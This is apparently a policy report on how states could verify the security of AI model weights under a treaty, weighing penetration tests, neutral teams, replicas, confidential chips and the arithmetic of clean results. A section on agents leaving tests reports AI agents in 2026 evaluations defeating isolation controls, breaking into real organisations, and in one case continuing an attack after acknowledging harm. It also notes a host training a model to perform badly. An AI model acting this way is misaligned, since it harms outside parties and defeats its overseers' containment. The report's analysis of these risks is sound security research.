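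Some evidence comes from systems that people actually use. AISI spent two weeks running several frontier models against a staging version of its own research platform, a near-copy for trying out changes, and found several real problems to fix. The models were helping the platform's owners, who could check every finding.

The consistency of the Zero Energy results creates a leak that human testers don't. If the verifier's agent gets in on every attempt, another copy with the same starting point would probably get in too, and the verifier still has the original at home. The verifier therefore learns from a fail that it already owns a program that can break into the site, even if the copy in the host's building is erased. The host should insist on repairing the flaws and running the same agent again before the verifier hears anything.

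The quality of the agent matters at least as much as the rules around it. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). On Zero Energy, one model failed every attempt and a model one generation newer succeeded every time. A test that uses an inspectable open-weight agent could therefore pass a site that the newest closed model would break into every time.

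This would be a bigger problem for a Chinese verifier than for an American one, at least for now. The verifier could ask to use the host's best model, but the host might have trained that model to perform badly. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, though by then the best closed models will presumably have improved further.

### Chips that promise secrecy

In principle, confidential computing might let one state run a secret software agent in another state's building. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program is running. The verifier would check the attestation from abroad, and the host could run the agent but not copy it.

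The arrangement works only if both states trust the chip's maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so China would have to trust that no American agency had influenced them, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Cankaya argues that states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their home governments.

The chips also have known weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys for signing attestations. Someone with those keys can falsely claim that a program is running in a protected area. The chipmakers don't promise protection against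 physical attacks like this. That is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a reputable cloud company, but in a treaty test the owner of the building may be the attacker.

Cankaya's alternative is to trust no chip that the other side could have tampered with. Each state would use simple devices it had made itself for the critical steps, and several devices would repeat the same calculation so that a rigged one would stand out. In a penetration test, recorders from both states could log everything the agent received and sent. Afterwards, in a room with no outside connection, another copy of the agent would get the same inputs and random numbers. If it produced different outputs, someone might have interfered with the original.

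A mismatch might also come from a technical fault. Cankaya points out that a verifier can't tell the cause from the mismatch alone, and that treating every bug as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The states would need to agree beforehand how to investigate, and run many trials to learn what ordinary faults look like. Cankaya also thinks guards, cameras and physical inspection will be necessary for the foreseeable future.

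### Erasing the agent

Both states want the agent erased after the test. The host wants to remove what the agent learned about its network, and the verifier wants to be sure that the host has not kept a copy of the agent. A computer's memory, unlike a human assessor's, can be erased completely, and there is a way to check that it has been.

The host fills all of the machine's memory and storage with fresh random data from the verifier, and the machine must send all of it back. A machine with 1 terabyte of space that returns 1 terabyte of random data has no room left for anything else. This works only if both sides know how much space the machine has, so inspectors would have to look for hidden chips. Shredding the drives and memory is cruder but easier to trust, and a few ruined servers would cost very little compared with a frontier model.

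Wiping the agent's computer does not undo changes to the network it attacked, where the agent may have created accounts, changed settings or left tools on other machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that found a different model's earlier work on a target and used it to save time and money. RAND expects that agents could exploit partly repaired systems faster and more cheaply than tests on fresh systems suggest. The verifier's next agent, or a criminal's, could likewise exploit anything the first one left behind.

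The host would have to rebuild the affected machines after the test, as it would after a test by people, and the working site might have to stop for days. Undoing only the changes shown in the recordings would require trusting that the recordings are complete, and an agent that wanted to leave something behind would try hardest to hide that change. The host could avoid this by having the agent attack a copy of the site, then destroying both the copy and the agent.

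## Testing a replica instead of the working site

A replica is a copy of the host's system that exists only for the test. The testers, whether people or AI agents, attack the copy and try to steal a file of random numbers, so they should never have contact with the real weights or the people who look after them.

### How the host would build it

The host needs only one of each kind of machine that stands between the outside world and the weights, and two or three of the repeated kinds so that the testers can try to move between them. It would not have to copy a whole data centre, which may contain a hundred thousand chips in repeating groups. The imaginary developer's replica would contain the weight store, a few servers that run the model, the system that checks passwords, the automated testing program and the monitoring software.

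There seems to be no published procedure for such a test, so these steps borrow from the EU's bank tests and the warhead exercises:

1. The two states agree which machines and accounts belong in the copy.
2. The host buys the same hardware and installs the same software with the same settings.
3. It fills the weight store with random numbers and replaces every real password and key.
4. A neutral team checks that the copy matches the working site.
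5. The testers attack for an agreed period, such as the 12 weeks in the EU rules.
6. The host repairs the copy and the working site, and the testers try the copy again.
7. Both sides watch the host wipe or shred the copy.

On a replica, testers can corrupt or delete the weights or crash the servers, which no developer would allow on a working site. The test can therefore cover sabotage as well as theft.

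A dummy file also lets the host hide the size of its model, because the states can agree on a standard size. But the standard should not be larger than the real model. At 50 gigabytes a day, a 5-terabyte dummy takes 100 days to copy and a 2-terabyte model takes 40, so a site that protects the dummy might not protect the model.

### What a copy leaves out

| Part of the site | How well it copies | Reason |
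|---|---|---|
| Software | Very well | The host can copy the files exactly |
| Network layout and settings | Well | Most settings are files too, but names and passwords have to change |
| Hardware | Fairly well | The host can buy the same models, but perhaps not from the same production batch |
| Daily changes | Badly | The copy stands still while engineers keep altering the working site |
| Suppliers | Badly | An outside firm is unlikely to build a copy of itself |
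| Building | Badly | The copy has different doors, cables, guards and neighbours |
| Staff | Hardly at all | The host can't ask 400 programmers to work on a pretend system |
| Attention of the monitoring staff | Hardly at all | People who know about a test watch more closely |

A copy of the imaginary developer's site would not include the programmer who gave away a password or the badly protected firm. The host could make up for the missing programmer by giving the testers an ordinary login. The testers might then find the forgotten account, but only if the copy contained it.

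Whether a replica has the same weaknesses as the working site depends on how the host makes the copy. If engineers build it from the developer's records, they will leave out any account that nobody recorded. Cloning the working machines would capture such an account, but also real passwords, employees' names and suppliers' addresses, which the host would want to remove before the test. A thorough clean-up could remove the weakness as well. For example, anyone preparing a copy of the network at the federal agency that CISA attacked would have deleted the former employee's password file.

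The monitoring staff's attention is probably the hardest thing to reproduce. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its own agents, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled an incident in early July did not know the extent of that behaviour. A replica would have contained the monitoring tool and raised the same alert, but it would not have reproduced the staff who judged the alert harmless or the gap between what the internal team and the leaders knew.

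A host could partly test its ordinary security staff by sending them the replica's alerts, unlabelled and mixed in with real ones, so that they respond as they normally would. But the staff would spend time on a simulated intrusion while a real one might be under way, and testers who watched the response would learn how long detection takes, the fact the host most wants to keep from a rival.

### Checking that the copy matches

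A host could cheat by making the copy more secure than the working site. It could install every patch, remove old accounts and switch on protections that its engineers find annoying. The verifier therefore needs evidence about the working site as well as the copy, but the host doesn't want to give the verifier access to that site.

Measurements taken at startup can help show that the replica matches the working site. As a computer starts up, a small chip can hash each piece of software before it runs, beginning with the lowest-level code. The chip then signs the list of hashes with a private key that should never leave it, and anyone with the matching public key can check which machine produced the list. If a server in the replica and one at the working site produce the same list, they started with the same software. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*,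 suggests linking signed measurements like these to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, and showing the proofs to third parties.

The lists have to stay hidden from the verifier, though. Most of the software is commercial or free, so the verifier could hash every published version itself and look for matches to learn which versions the host's site runs. The measuring devices can prevent this by hashing the software together with a secret random number, as in a cryptographic commitment. Both sites must use the same number so that identical software still gives identical strings.

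The states would also have to agree on which settings may differ between the replica and the working site. Each server has its own name, address and keys, so a hash of everything would never match. The comparison has to skip those items, and a dishonest host would hide its differences among them. For example, permissions decide who can read the weights, and they are full of names that the host would have changed for the copy.

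Inspectors can check much of the hardware. Harack and colleagues think a state could show which equipment a data centre contains and how it is connected, using the methods of nuclear arms control: building inspections, monitored entrances and sensors that detect tampering but not what the chips compute. Inspectors might work intensively at first and later return only for equipment changes, random checks or challenge inspections.

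Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the inside of the most advanced chips without destroying them, or to prove that two such chips are identical. A host has little reason to weaken its own chips, but a third state might tamper with one shipment. If that shipment went to the working site and a clean one went into the replica, the test would miss the problem even if the host and the rival had both been honest.

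### Letting chance pick the unit

Choosing the test units at random removes most of the host's reason to build a replica that is more secure than the working site. The host builds and seals ten identical units, each with its own servers, network equipment and controls. Two are then chosen at random for the testers, and the other eight go into service. Since the host doesn't know beforehand which units the testers will attack, it has to add any extra protection to all ten, so the working site gets it too.

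The verifier could name the two units, but the host might worry that the verifier had already tampered with one of them through a supplier. A coin-flip protocol avoids this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording the traffic of AI data centres, uses such protocols so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. In a simple version, the units are numbered 0 to 9. Each state secretly chooses a number and gives the other a cryptographic commitment to it, and then both reveal their numbers. If the host chose 7 and the verifier chose 6, the sum is 13 and its last digit picks unit 3. Neither state can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

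How much this catches depends on how many of the units are weak:

| Weak units among the ten | Chance that the two attacked include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 100% |

The testers would then still have to find the weakness. But the first row is a problem because every unit in service holds the same weights, and a thief needs only one bad unit. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that random inspection of chips works well against cheating that requires many altered devices, but badly when a single one is enough to get inside.

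The low chance of catching a single weak unit matters less for deliberate cheating than it seems. A host would cheat to save money or spare its engineers trouble, and it would save very little unless it cut corners on most of the units. Repeated testing also helps, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues about a state that can't risk being caught even once. If a host always leaves one unit in ten weak, that unit has a 59% chance of being selected at least once in four rounds, and an 89% chance in ten. Fear of getting caught won't prevent honest mistakes, though, and each round has an 80% chance of missing a single unit that a technician has misconfigured.

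Random choice works only for parts of a site that come in multiples. A developer may have hundreds of similar groups of servers, but it probably has only one system that checks passwords and one set of programmers. The imaginary developer's forgotten account belonged to its only automated testing program. The host would have to copy such shared systems in the ordinary way, without the protection that random choice provides.

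New units also have fewer hurried fixes and leftover accounts than old ones. A better version of the scheme would take a unit that has been running for a year, remove the weights and real keys, load the dummy file and give it to the testers. Whether the unit was new or old, the host probably couldn't return it to service after the attack without rebuilding it. If the host scrapped two of every ten units, hardware would cost 25% more for each unit left in service.

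### A good copy is a place to practise

A thief would also want an accurate replica of the site to practise on. Intelligence services already seem to build their own replicas, which requires spying on the target first.

In February 2026 The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* described a Chinese platform called Expedition Cloud. According to its files, attackers practise on replicas of "the real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina, including power, energy transmission and transport networks. A reconnaissance group maps the replica, and an attack group uses the map to carry out an operation. The platform records all traffic and every decision so analysts can replay an attack and compare teams. These recordings are apparently the main product of an exercise, ahead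 of any skills the hackers gain.

The documents came from an unsecured server that had apparently collected them from a developer's malware-infected personal device. They included source code, work reports and private family files. Independent experts consulted by The Record were highly confident that the documents were authentic because they contained so much varied technical detail. Neither CyberPeace, the company that built the platform, nor the Chinese embassy in London responded to questions.

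Who ordered the platform is less certain. The documents name no state customer, according to The Record, though the experts saw no explanation that didn't involve the Chinese state. NetAskari, the specialist blog that first reported the documents, identifies the customer in *Critical strike* as the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. It relies partly on a contact list of the ministry's staff, and notes that the written brief has no letterhead or signature. The files, which date back to 2021, contain no specific mission, so they don't show that anyone used the platform before a real attack. One diagram that NetAskari found also lists individual training and exercises between attackers and defenders, which many countries hold on similar systems.

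Expedition Cloud would be one of many such projects in China. Nineteen of the country's 34 provinces had built or were building cyber ranges when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed them in about 2022. CSET examined the five ranges with demonstrable ties to the military or security services, two of which let users train on industrial control systems. It warned that hackers might rehearse attacks on copies of defenders' networks before carrying them out. This was a forecast about what the ranges made possible, and the leaked documents are the best public support for it so far.

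Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne told The Record that hackers could break in once to map a network, practise on a copy, and return later to move through the real one quickly. A thief could use the time saved to copy model weights. If defenders noticed the intrusion after 14 days, a thief as slow as CISA's team at the infrastructure operator would get nothing. If practice cut the time needed to get as far as that team did from two weeks to two days, the thief would have 12 days to copy weights and, at 50 gigabytes a day, could take 600 gigabytes. That is only 12% of a 5-terabyte model, but nearly half of a version compressed to a quarter of the size.

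A replica built under a treaty would spare the rival an initial break-in to learn the site's design, and it would be more accurate than anything a spy could reconstruct. The host can reduce the damage by keeping the replica on its own territory, letting no recordings leave the room, and using testers from a neutral country. These measures help little if the testers work for the rival and remember enough to rebuild the replica at home. A more accurate replica makes the test results more reliable, but it also gives the rival better practice for attacking the real site.

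Destroying the replica may leave information about it elsewhere. Expedition Cloud's designers separated its internal network from the outside and used one-way devices to control traffic between them, but strangers still got the plans because of one developer's computer. The engineers who build a treaty replica would also have drawings, settings files and emails, which the host would have to protect as carefully as the replica itself.

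### When agents leave the test

A replica is supposed to keep the attack away from real systems. In 2026 several organisations testing AI agents found that their test environments had not done this.

| Who ran the test | When | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First unauthorised communication between agents on 12 May, containment from 19 July | Agents reached dozens of Hugging Face servers and an OpenAI research cluster |
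| Anthropic, with the testing company Irregular | Earliest case in April, found in late July | 6 of 141,006 runs, three outside organisations |
| AISI | Test began on 25 July, found on 28 July | 19 unsanctioned actions |

The figures come from the organisations' own accounts, which differ in how much they reveal. OpenAI's agents defeated controls that were meant to isolate them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding that left test machines connected to the internet after Anthropic had told its models they were not. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions on their own. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of the 19 actions, AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet to give them the conditions of a real attacker. AISI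 contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI says its incident in those tests was separate from the Hugging Face attack. In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not give the total number.

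Even at a rate of one escape in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 separate runs would have about a 10% chance of at least one escape, which would matter to a treaty. The true figure could be much higher, because those agents had no instructions to leave their test networks, while an agent that tests weight security has to look for a way to get a large file out.

The more realistic a replica is, the more reasonable it is for an AI agent to mistake real systems for part of the exercise, as Anthropic's models often did. But telling the agent which targets are real may not be enough. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports on the reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. In July, Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during an AISI test. When AISI repeated the situation and told the model that its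 target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model often acknowledged the harm and continued. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

A faithful replica would contain the real names of the host's servers and suppliers. If the verifier's agent escaped, those names would lead it to the working site, and the host could not easily tell an accident from an attack. The host should therefore change every name and address that points outside the copy, though this makes the replica slightly less accurate. It could also simulate a small internet inside the test network, with stand-ins for the email service and the outside monitoring firm, so the agent has somewhere to send the dummy file.

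The copy would ideally have no physical connection to anything else. Harack and colleagues warn that blocking cables is easy, but blocking every radio signal, sound and careless employee is not. Live supervision would be the next safeguard. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

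### A published design that anyone may attack

All these precautions exist because the host's system is secret. The states could instead agree on a published design for storing and running model weights, build a copy of it, and pay anyone who steals the dummy file. A rival that took part would learn little beyond the published design.

In the same way, the encryption methods that protect most internet traffic are public, and only the keys are secret. As Harack and colleagues note, anyone who broke these methods would stand to gain enormously, yet they have held up.

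Public designs already exist as a starting point. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models, but not for training them, at the top level of RAND's security scale. The parts of the system are strictly separated, and one-way devices let data pass in only one direction. The hardware has only the features it needs, and engineers prove mathematically that the critical parts behave as specified. RAND says such sites could be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it estimated that the missing security measures would take about five years. The difference is that these sites would accept severe limits, with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for a popular chatbot, and calls for detailed designs and prototypes.

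*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is another starting point, a first version of a standard for protecting AI systems against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Harack and colleagues address a related problem and argue for making public the designs of equipment that would verify an AI agreement. Rival states might develop this equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, but they could still miss flaws. If the designs were public, other states, companies and independent researchers could attack them too, and large prizes would attract more scrutiny than even a great power could organise. Paying only for flaws that nobody has reported yet would encourage people to report them quickly, and the prizes could rise with each new version.

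Publishing the design would probably help weight security in the same way. Flaws in it should be found about as quickly as those in other shared software, so a rival that found one and kept quiet would have to expect someone else to claim the prize. It would also be easier to check that a site matches the test copy, since the list of approved software would no longer have to be secret.

The bounty would have to compete with what an intelligence service would pay. The SharePoint exploit at Pwn2Own earned its finder $100,000, and a way to reach the stored weights of a model that cost hundreds of times that much to train should be worth a lot more. Both states could put the prize money in escrow in advance, so that neither could refuse to pay for an embarrassing result. An unclaimed prize would still be weak evidence of security, because the best attackers may work for governments that forbid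 them to take part, or may be saving the flaws they found.

If every developer in both countries used a common design, one undiscovered flaw would also expose them all, whereas a thief who breaks into one developer's private system has to start again at the next. The public can attack code, or a test copy connected to the internet, but a neutral team would still have to test whether an intruder could tamper with cables in a guarded building or bribe the night staff.

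The nearest thing to an open test of this kind is a small project in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes installing the company's verification equipment on two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips between them, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to prove where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute plans the attacks, which include physical tampering and hidden network channels, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results, good or bad, along with the methods and a reference design, and have 18 months to do so.

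This description comes from Lucid, which hopes the project will advance its technology, and it covers plans rather than findings. The institute is also attacking claims about how chips are used, not trying to steal weights. But a treaty test could copy the project's rules that the builder makes repairs, a separate attacker chooses its own methods, and failures must be published. Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

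## How much assurance each restriction costs

Neutral testers, sealed results and replicas all keep knowledge from the rival, but each can make a clean result less convincing. A result is clean if the testers report no way to reach the weights. How much it should reassure the verifier depends on how likely it was before the test that a way in existed, and how likely the testers were to find and report it if there was one.

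### What a clean result proves

Let *p* be the verifier's estimate, before the test, of the chance that a usable access path exists. Let *d* be the test's detection power, the chance that the team finds and reports a path if there is one. Suppose that half of 100 sites have a path (p = 0.5) and that a first-rate team tests them all with d = 0.8. It reports a path at 40 of the 50 weak sites and misses the other 10. The 50 sound sites also get clean reports, which makes 60 clean reports, 10 of them wrong. A verifier with a clean report should therefore put the chance of a path at 10 in 60, or 17%. For any values:

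*chance of a path after a clean report = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)*

The numerator counts the weak sites the team missed, and the denominator counts all the clean reports. The formula assumes that testers never report a path that doesn't exist, which is reasonable if they have to show that they moved the dummy file.

Nobody seems to have measured either number for an AI developer, so all the values here are illustrative. But governments have used such numbers before. In 1961 Fisk told McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that America's long-range network had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting and identifying a surface nuclear explosion of 5 kilotons or more in the Soviet Union or China (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*).

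Each remedy lowers d. Starting again from p = 0.5:

- A neutral team with less skilled hackers might have d = 0.4. A clean report then leaves a 38% chance of a path.
- If the top team attacks a replica that contains only 60% of the working site's paths, d falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which leaves 34%.
- The neutral team on the same replica has d = 0.24, which leaves 43%.
- Two neutral teams working independently would both miss a path 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Together they have d = 0.64, which leaves 26%.

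The neutral team on a replica hardly tells the verifier anything, since months of work move the estimate from 50% to 43%.

The 17% figure assumes that the rival reports every flaw it finds. If its team has reasons to keep flaws secret and reports only half of what it finds, d is 0.4 for everyone else. At the 100 sites, the team would find 40 paths and report 20. Of the 80 clean reports, 30 would be wrong, which is 38% again. But the rival would know how to enter 20 of those 30 sites, a quarter of all the sites with clean reports. A neutral team with d = 0.4 would also leave 30 weak sites with clean reports, but nobody would have learned from its tests how to enter them.

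The starting estimate matters as much as the testers do. Many experts doubt that developers could stop a determined state, so a verifier might reasonably start from p = 0.9. A clean report from the honest top team would lower that estimate to 64%, and one from the neutral team would lower it to 84%. A confident host that started from 10% would lower its estimate to 2% after the same top-team report, so one test will not settle the disagreement between the two governments.

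The formula leaves out the benefit of the host repairing what the testers report. If each weak site had a single path and every repair worked, the honest top team would leave 10 weak sites in 100 and the neutral team 30. Both states gain from these repairs, whatever the verifier learns about the result.

### Measuring the testers

The states could measure d by building practice sites, planting paths in them and counting how many the team finds. If a neutral team finds 8 of 20, the best estimate of d is 0.4, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.64. After a clean report on a real site, the chance that a path exists could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 45%. Finding 80 of 200 would narrow that range to about 35% to 40%. No human team could attack 200 sites for 12 weeks each, but an AI agent might come close. Planted paths are probably easier to find than natural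 ones, because somebody had to think of them.

Reporting only pass or fail does not by itself lower d, because the testers look just as hard, but it stops the verifier from seeing how hard they looked. Suppose the verifier thinks the neutral team is equally likely to have done its job (d = 0.4) or to have been lazy or corrupt (d = 0.1). The verifier should then use the average, 0.25, and the remaining doubt after a pass is 43% instead of 38%. In this example, distrust of the testers reduces assurance about as much as moving the test to a replica. Random checks of the testers' logs would restore some of that assurance.

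### Why real tests do worse

The 26% figure for two neutral teams is too optimistic because teams tend to miss the same things. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar approach in software engineering, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Experiments found that this made the software more reliable, but much less than if the teams' mistakes had been independent, partly because some problems are hard for everybody.

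Access paths probably vary in the same way. Suppose a neutral team finds easy paths 70% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and that the two kinds are equally common. Its d is still 0.4 on average, but two such teams leave a 31% chance of a path instead of 26%. Nine independent teams could bring that chance down to 1%, but with this mixture nine teams would leave 16%. Nearly all of that 16% comes from hard paths, which are the kind an intelligence service has the patience to look for. The states would do better to hire teams with different training and tools than more teams of the same kind.

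Testing on a replica limits the assurance a test can give, however many teams take part. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the real site has an exploitable path, and a 60% chance that the replica would include it. Even if the testers would find any path in the replica, a test that finds nothing still leaves a 29% chance that the real site has one.

The formula also describes the site only on the days of the test. Suppose that each month the host's own changes have a 5% chance of opening a new path. After a clean report from the top team, the chance that a path exists would rise from 17% back to 50% in ten months. It would reach 50% in a little over four months after the neutral team's report, and in less than three after the neutral team's test on a replica. If the monthly chance of a new path were 2%, the rise to 50% after the top team's report would take about two years. If a treaty test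 took as long as the EU's bank tests, its result could be out of date before anyone signed the certificate.

Repairs count as changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time without the fix causing trouble. Huawei's first repair in 2019 is an example. A host that fails a test and patches the attack path should therefore face another test of the whole site.

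A penetration test result can become outdated even if the site doesn't change, because attackers improve. OpenAI's models improved on the Zero Energy network within one model generation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, expect that inspection rules for AI would need continuous revision because capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The inspection rules for chemical weapons, by contrast, date from 1997 and largely still hold.

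Finally, d always refers to a particular kind of attacker. A red team whose contract forbids bribery and burglary cannot find a path that requires them. If a third of the usable paths did, the top team's d would fall from 0.8 to 0.53, and a clean report would leave a 32% chance that a usable path exists.

### Why testing can't prove a very low risk

A government might want more assurance than these odds give, such as 99% confidence that nobody could steal the weights in the next two years. Littlewood and Strigini explained why testing alone can't provide that much confidence in complex software. They were writing about critical aircraft systems, which are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours.

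Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant but unknown rate, and an observer who knew nothing about it beforehand has watched it run for a time *t₀* without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then *t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of another billion would require watching the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

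By the same reasoning, 12 weeks of failed attacks on the weights would give about a 10% chance that the site holds out for two more years against equally good attackers who keep trying. For a 95% chance, the testers would have to fail for 38 years. The analogy is loose, because attackers search on purpose and learn as they go, and defenders can throw them out. But it does show that a 12-week test is weak evidence of security over several years.

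More testing also brings diminishing returns. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults rarely affect ordinary users, but an attacker who knows about one can trigger it on purpose.

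Anyone who wants very high confidence after a short test must therefore get most of it beforehand, from other evidence. A good record with the same design helps less than it seems to. If ten sites built to one design had all been secure, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for an observer with no earlier opinion would give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance (92%) of being secure. Even that figure assumes the ten were secure, when people would know only that nobody had noticed a theft. Mathematical proof that software behaves as specified is stronger evidence, but it applies to a description of the system, which leaves out parts of the real site such as its cables and night staff.

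In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself, such as whether the test equipment was completely trustworthy, had become more important. AI agents would have the same effect on attack tests. If an agent attacked a replica 10,000 times, most of the doubt would be about whether the replica matched the site, and very little about the number of attempts.

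Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that what testing can show has a fixed limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Where the evidence falls short, they think people should openly relax the requirement, as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the tests can prove.

### What the guards at Y-12 knew

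These calculations all assume that the host does not prepare for the test. In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE), beat four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

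According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards who took part in the test had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had affected their actions. The investigators watched the simulations and saw that a defender could tell from certain early events which attack had begun. They called the test results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

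The investigation does not show whether the preview turned two defeats into victories or the simulations were simply wrong, and the preview made it impossible to tell. Suppose notice lets a host stop half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This lowers a test's d from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the chance of a path after a clean report from 17% to 38%. If notice let the host stop all of them, a clean report would not lower the estimated chance of a path at all.

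Several of the more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors whom the investigators interviewed described a pattern going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and guards had parked trucks nearby to shoot from behind. They also said managers had swapped in the best guards or kept six or seven extra armed ones on standby, and some guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots. The investigators found the testimony credible, although they had no documentary evidence and two employees accused of leaking test information denied doing so.

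Wackenhut, which guarded the site, also helped to plan the tests. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the company received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding" rating for the period up to July 2003. The guards may have fared differently under other testers. POGO's *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* reports that when the department's own inspection team tested them, witnesses described the outcome as "pretty ugly". This is weak evidence, because POGO is a campaigning group and its sources were anonymous.

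Another test was compromised in 2012. After a security breach that July, the department sent inspectors to Y-12, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) followed within three months. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the department had emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which passed it on until it reached shift captains and the guards under them. They used it as a "training aid". The employees said they had not noticed the document's heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key".

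In a treaty test, someone on the host's side always knows about the test, because a government has to let the testers in. The EU's bank tests handle this by telling only a small control team, but a government whose promise is being tested has more reason to warn its developers than a bank has to warn its own staff. In the 2003 case, the manager noticed something wrong because he had a prediction to compare with the result. As a partial remedy, the states could ask an outside team, or an AI agent working on a replica, for a sealed prediction before each test, and investigate any site that did much better than expected.

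### The remedies compared

The last column of the table gives the probability that a path exists after a clean report, if that probability was 50% before the test. It assumes that the host had no opportunity to prepare.

| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What leaks | Chance of a path that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | What is in the host's documents | Very little | 50% |
| Rival's top team, honest report | Everything the team finds | All of it, to the rival | 17% |
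| Rival's top team, reporting half its finds | Everything the team finds | All of it, and the host can't repair the rest | 38% for everyone else |
| Neutral team, sealed result | Pass or fail | What the testers remember or a spy steals | 38%, or 43% if the verifier half distrusts the testers |
| Two neutral teams, sealed results | Pass or fail | The same, with twice as many people to recruit | 26%, or 31% if some paths are hard for everyone |
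| Mixed team in separate groups | Pass or fail, and what its own members see | Part of a path | Probably between 17% and 38% |
| Rival's top team on a replica, honest report | The replica's design and flaws | A plan for building a practice site | 34% |
| Neutral team on a replica, sealed result | Pass or fail | Least of all the tests | 43% |
| Neutral team on the working site, rival's top team on a replica | Pass or fail, and the replica's design and flaws | A plan for building a practice site | 24% |
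| Verifier's AI agent, erased afterwards | Pass or fail, and so whether its own program can get in | Whatever the agent smuggles out | Depends on the agent |

Together, the two restrictions reduce assurance by less than the sum of their separate effects. Replacing the rival's team with a neutral one raises the remaining chance by 21 percentage points, and moving the rival's team to a replica raises it by 17. Moving the neutral team to a replica adds only about six points, because the neutral test provides little assurance to begin with. A host could present that as a small concession, but the verifier would lose nearly half of the 12 or 13 points of reassurance that the neutral test offered.

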